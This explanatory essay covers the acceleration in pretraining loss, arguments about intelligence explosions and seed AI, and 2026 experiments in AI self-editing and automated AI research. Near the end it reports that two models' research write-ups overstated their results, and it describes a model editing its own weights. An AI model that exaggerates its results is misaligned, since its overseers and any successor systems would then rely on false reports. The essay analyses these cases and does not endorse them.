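*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written by Cotra and Denain with Tom Cunningham for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

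Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have been badly wrong. A drop of 0.15 would take almost seven years at the old rate, but it takes less than one at the new rate.

Scaling laws relate loss to size, data and computation, not to time, so this acceleration does not refute them. A graph of loss against time also depends on when a company buys more computers and changes its methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. gw (2026), writing from outside the company in *gw's Shortform*, similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then benefited from two years of improvements and spare computing power at once. If so, the acceleration may be a one-time catch-up, and extending the new trend could be as misleading as extending the old one.

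Part of the break may also come from how loss is measured. If a passage has a total loss of 20, splitting it into 25 tokens gives a loss per token of 0.8, while splitting it into 20 longer tokens gives 1.0, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a switch to longer tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

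The abilities did not follow the loss closely either. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, yet its models improved enormously through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki with figures that show how far the two can separate. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

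| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored well below o3. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but loss does not measure whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

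OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports no matching break in Epoch's index or METR's. METR's researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, so scores and loss can change independently. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear and the two companies use different test data.

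Pachocki argues that the next big abilities will come from further reductions in loss, and expects some at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate and about three years at the old one. Pachocki does not know what the abilities will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. It was also not clear beforehand that mathematical discoveries would begin near 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

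### The highest level a system could reach

Makers sometimes know the best result a system could achieve before they train it. Against a perfect opponent, a program can at best draw at noughts and crosses, and it will lose at Nim if it starts from a losing position. These limits follow from the rules of the games, so they apply to every learner, though a particular learner may not reach them.

Makers have no comparable way to predict broader abilities. The constant $E$ in the scaling law is a limit only on predicting text. A model that reached it could still gain new abilities from reinforcement learning, as o1 and o3 did without any real change in loss. Researchers also disagree about the value of $E$. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the 2022 formula to data recovered from the original graphs and estimated $E$ at 1.82 instead of 1.69. That difference is larger than the improvement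 the original formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

OpenAI does not know the corresponding floor for its own code. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening loss curve could mean that a system is about to either stall or improve a great deal, and its makers could not tell which from the curve alone.

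### What unpredictability does not show

Makers' uncertainty about what a system will do is not evidence that it will surpass them, though people who expect machines to surpass their makers sometimes treat it that way. A program that picks legal chess moves at random is just as unpredictable as a champion engine, but it loses to almost anyone. People can very confidently predict that the champion engine will beat a human player, even though they can't predict its moves.

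Greater uncertainty about the level a system will reach can raise or lower the chance that it beats its makers. Suppose the makers would score 100 on some scale and expect their system to score 80, with errors that follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10, the system has about a 2 per cent chance of beating them. If the standard deviation is 40, the chance rises to 31 per cent. But if they expect a score of 120, the same increase in standard deviation lowers the chance from 98 to 69 per cent. For a given expected score, more uncertainty moves the chance towards one half but never past it.

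The expected score therefore matters, and people can't estimate it just from not knowing what will happen. In 2023 somebody could have argued that OpenAI's pre-training was about to improve sharply because nobody knew where it would go next. They would have been right that nobody knew, but the loss then hardly moved for almost three years, although the same argument would have seemed brilliant in January 2026.

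The claim that a system may well surpass its makers requires a reason to think their level is within reach, and not knowing where the system will stop improving doesn't provide one. For a given task, someone has to show that the learner can get information its makers lack, that something can still tell better answers from worse ones above the makers' own level, and that there is enough data and computation to keep the improvement going that far. A record of similar systems passing people at similar tasks is better still, since it tests all of these conditions at once. Such a record now exists for mathematics but not for running a company, where the makers' inability to predict what the next model will do leaves open whether it will surpass them.

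Anyone who is certain that a system will stall is also predicting the highest level it can reach, and that prediction needs to be based on a known limit or a good forecast.

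## Whether a machine could make a better machine in turn

If people can build a machine that thinks better than they do, that machine may be able to build one that thinks better still. The second machine could then build a third, and so on, so people would have to build only the first. How far the series could go depends mainly on whether the improvements grow, shrink or stay the same size from one machine to the next.

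### Good's intelligence explosion

Jack Good, Turing's wartime colleague, described such a series in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

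His best-known version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

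The first two steps show only that the machine would design better machines than people can, but step 3 requires it to design machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that if people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so a better designer should be able to improve on it.

This repair works less well for a machine that learned its abilities. If a trained model is good mainly because of its data and computing power, a better designer with the same data and computers may not build a much better one. The problem applies to Good's own machine, because he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuits and to need training like a baby.

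Step 4 also needs more support, because the improvements could keep getting smaller, and that would not be an explosion. Good accepted in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

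1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers calls these *defeaters*.

He supports premise 1 partly with evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to do it faster. He also expects that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

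Premise 2 depends on whether people make AI by a method they can easily improve. Sexual reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. He considers machine learning more promising because people can improve the learning rule or continue the training, and the progress of language models since 2010 supports his view.

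Premise 3 relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that a gain in intelligence always brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design must also be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. If $G_0$ is the makers' intelligence and each machine is at least $\delta$ times as intelligent as its maker, then after $n$ generations

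$$G_n \ge \delta^n G_0.$$

With $\delta$ at 1.1, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Chalmers considers this thesis the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one to attack. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Chiang expresses this last doubt when he remarks that nobody can raise another person's IQ.

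Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their ability was fairly small, yet only Turing designed anything important, namely a computer. This is weak evidence, because many people of great ability never design anything comparable, and Turing could build on other people's work.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't assume a single scale of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would grow only as far as they depend on that one. For example, machines could become extraordinary programmers without becoming much better at making peace.

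### When the series levels off

Suppose the makers score 100 on some scale, their first machine scores 110, and each later gain is $r$ times the one before. The gains add up like the ideas in Turing's comparison with an atomic pile. The total gain approaches $10/(1-r)$ if $r$ is less than 1, and grows without limit otherwise.

| Generations | Each gain half the last | Each gain 90% of the last | Equal gains | Each gain 10% larger |
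|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 119 | 141 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 120 | 165 | 200 | 259 |
| 50 | 120 | 199 | 600 | 11,739 |
| Limit | 120 | 200 | None | None |

The four cases look the same after one generation, so a first success is no evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. But even if progress levels off, later machines can still end up far above their human makers. If each gain is 90 per cent of the last, for example, the total approaches ten times the first gain.

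Scores could also grow without limit but too slowly for an explosion. If each generation's gain is 10 divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on), the score has no limit, but it takes 12,367 generations to rise from 100 to 200.

The result also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some other measure. For example, a series that grows by 10 per cent each time goes up in equal steps on a logarithmic scale. The question is therefore clear only for a measure that people have a reason to care about, such as how many research problems a system can solve.

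Each generation of machines may also take less time to design than the last. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that assumes computing speed doubles after every two years of design work. If the designers are themselves programs running on the new computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would stop speed from increasing forever, but faster designers could still make a series of modest improvements quickly.

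### Seed AI

Yudkowsky said in a November 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, that he had invented the term *seed AI*. He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007 made the central idea more explicit: a seed AI gets better at improving itself as well as at its tasks.

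A child machine learns within a design that someone else gave it. In the notation used earlier, its state $s$ changes but its learning rule $U$ stays fixed. A seed AI would rewrite $U$ too. In Turing's plan the experimenter changes $U$, so a seed AI is like a child machine that does the experimenter's job itself.

Michie, for example, concluded that MENACE's rewards and punishments were too strong. A seed AI in MENACE's place would have worked this out for itself and changed them.

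Getting faster is not enough to make a system better at improving itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run more efficiently. Its makers can apply it to its own code, which might make it 20 per cent more efficient the first time and 3 per cent the second. After a few more rounds the gains stop. The program does the same work faster, but it has not learned any new ways to make code efficient.

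Yudkowsky's definition also fits language models badly, since most of what they can do is in their parameters, which nobody can read like source code. Companies mostly take another approach, using AI agents to help with the research that produces the next model. The methods can then improve from one generation to the next without any single system having to rewrite itself.

### The bootstrap fallacy

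Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, describes a common view among AI researchers that expecting a machine to improve itself without limit is a fallacy, which they called the *bootstrap fallacy*. For half a century, researchers had built learning programs that began well and then stopped making progress. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM, which explored elementary mathematics, and its successor Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb.

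Hall gives two further arguments for this view. The first is that every known animal stops learning at some level, and chimpanzees will never build an artificial chimpanzee however long they try. The second is that a learner needs some bias towards certain kinds of answer to learn quickly, but the same bias makes it worse at finding other kinds.

Hall replies that there may be a level of ability, which he calls *universality*, above which a learner can keep improving indefinitely. If so, the failures show only that AM, Eurisko and chimpanzees were below it. Evolution continued past single-celled life, though one might have expected it to stall there because more complex organisms can vary in far more ways.

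Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of a system that can keep learning. Individual scientists forget things, die and become less open to new ideas, but he sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, and that community could keep improving.

The example of science shows that a group can get past its members' limits, but science has also had ever more people, money and instruments. A community of machines might need similar growth in computing power and experiments. Hall expected improvement to be gradual for a related reason, since he thought it would take many machines as capable as research scientists. But he wrongly predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers.

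### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy lists many other obstacles, including the physical limit on how much any computer can calculate, though he thinks present machines are very far from it. Some problems, such as draughts, leave no room for improvement because researchers have already worked out perfect play. Others cannot be solved at any level of intelligence.

One of his arguments would rule out self-improvement altogether. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. On his argument, the rewriting was part of how the program reached the solution, so it could solve the problem all along and has not improved. By the same reasoning, no child who cannot do algebra could ever learn it. The argument treats what a system could do after changing as something it can do now. Like Mahoney's bound on self-improving programs, it also leaves out anything the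 system learns from outside.

Undetected errors are a more practical obstacle. If each redesign had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 redesigns would be 63 per cent. Later versions might find and repair some of these faults, but they would rely on tools and tests that earlier versions had made.

It may also be hard to tell whether a change is an improvement. A new version might be better at chess but worse at poker, and to become more intelligent, a system needs a test for intelligence above its own level. The problem is less serious where a program can check the answers and worst for judgments such as which research question is worth pursuing.

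### An introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a new version of the idea that self-improvement needs a minimum level of ability. They draw on von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which carries a description of itself. They suggest that sustained self-improvement similarly requires *introspection*, a system's ability to simulate its own operation and try out changes on the simulation.

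They rely on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain its own complete text and compute with it. The simplest example is a *quine*, a program that prints its own text. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code and can modify any part of it. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

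In their view, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can comment on their own reasoning, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their parameters and the machinery that runs them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that models which criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse without outside feedback on which answers are right.

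The theorem shows that such a program can exist, but it doesn't show that language models need to be like it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept this, and call introspection only a candidate for a necessary condition. Introspection may well be necessary for a system that has to redesign every part of itself without help. But a machine does not have to understand itself to build a better one. Evolution had no model of itself, and people have improved neural networks for decades without understanding their own brains. The lack of an outside check also explains why revision stalls, without assuming a threshold.

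### Systems that edit themselves

Several recent systems change themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a collection of AI agents that rewrite their own code. It tests new versions on programming problems and uses their scores to decide which to keep. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process stay fixed. Its agents rewrite the software that directs a language model, not the model's parameters.

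In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further by letting a model edit its own 27 billion parameters. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that in each session the model received a copy of its parameters, a place to write code, and graded answers to practice mathematics problems. It could not use ordinary training tools, but it could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it.

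Eight sessions under the main set of rules produced three edits and five withdrawals. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Another raised it by 4.0 percentage points, and the third had no clear effect. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves.

The experiment shows that a model can improve itself to some extent without full introspection. Each session started from the original parameters, so the experiment does not show a series of improvements. Nobody tested whether the improved model was better at editing itself, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

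One model can also modify another. Researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016 per cent of a small model's parameters, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a similar case, in which Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training. In both cases a stronger model improved a weaker one, so neither is an example of a machine making something better than itself.

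### AI agents as AI researchers

To make a better successor, a machine would probably have to find better training methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could do this. The agents had to invent a method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

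GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. The newer models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are not a fair test of invention.

This is a demanding comparison, because the human method had worked well enough to publish and many human ideas don't. It also involves only one method. But an AI researcher that exaggerates its results would be a poor choice to run a long series of improvements, since each generation would build on false reports from the last.

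Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

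The agents did all the engineering without human help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

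Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. The agents seem to have lacked good judgment about evidence more than they lacked ideas or technical skill.

Agents do much better when they have a number to improve. Claude agents beat two human researchers at training a strong model with a weak one, a task with an easily calculated score. The company Prime Intellect later gave agents another task with a clear score, training a small language model in as few steps as possible. People had reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method.

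AI companies already use agents for a good deal of their research. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March 2026 to 35 per cent in October. It warns that some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

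Infobae also reports that the pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

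### Forecasts

METR has estimated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed that analysis from the published report.

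Mowshowitz notes that this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI agents do more and more of the research that produces their successors, and they surpass the best human researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz adds that, by a naive extrapolation from METR's estimate, full self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, may be less than a year away. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

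This extrapolation assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A deliberate slowdown would be one of Chalmers's defeaters, and he thought a lack of will or active prevention was more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than any limit on intelligence. There has already been at least one small pause, when OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning after a security incident in July, according to Help Net Security.

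Early forecasts have a poor record. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach this stage by 1978, then in 1965 moved the date to 2000. Yudkowsky forecast in 1996 that it would happen by 2021, and later withdrew the estimate. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years. Forecasts can also be too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasters now have an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research, which Good and Yudkowsky lacked. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is wide, so any date extrapolated from it is very uncertain.

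Research could also speed up without causing an explosion. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, expects very rapid progress but calculates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If that strength corresponds to the ratio $r$ in the series above, $r$ is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and an initial gain of 10 points would produce a total gain of only 11 to 12.5.

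Naam and METR could both be right, because AI could double the speed of research now even if each round of improvement contributes less to the next. METR's estimate measures the current speed of progress, but the dispute is about how that speed will change as the systems improve. Repeating the measurement on the next few generations of models would be the most direct way to find out.
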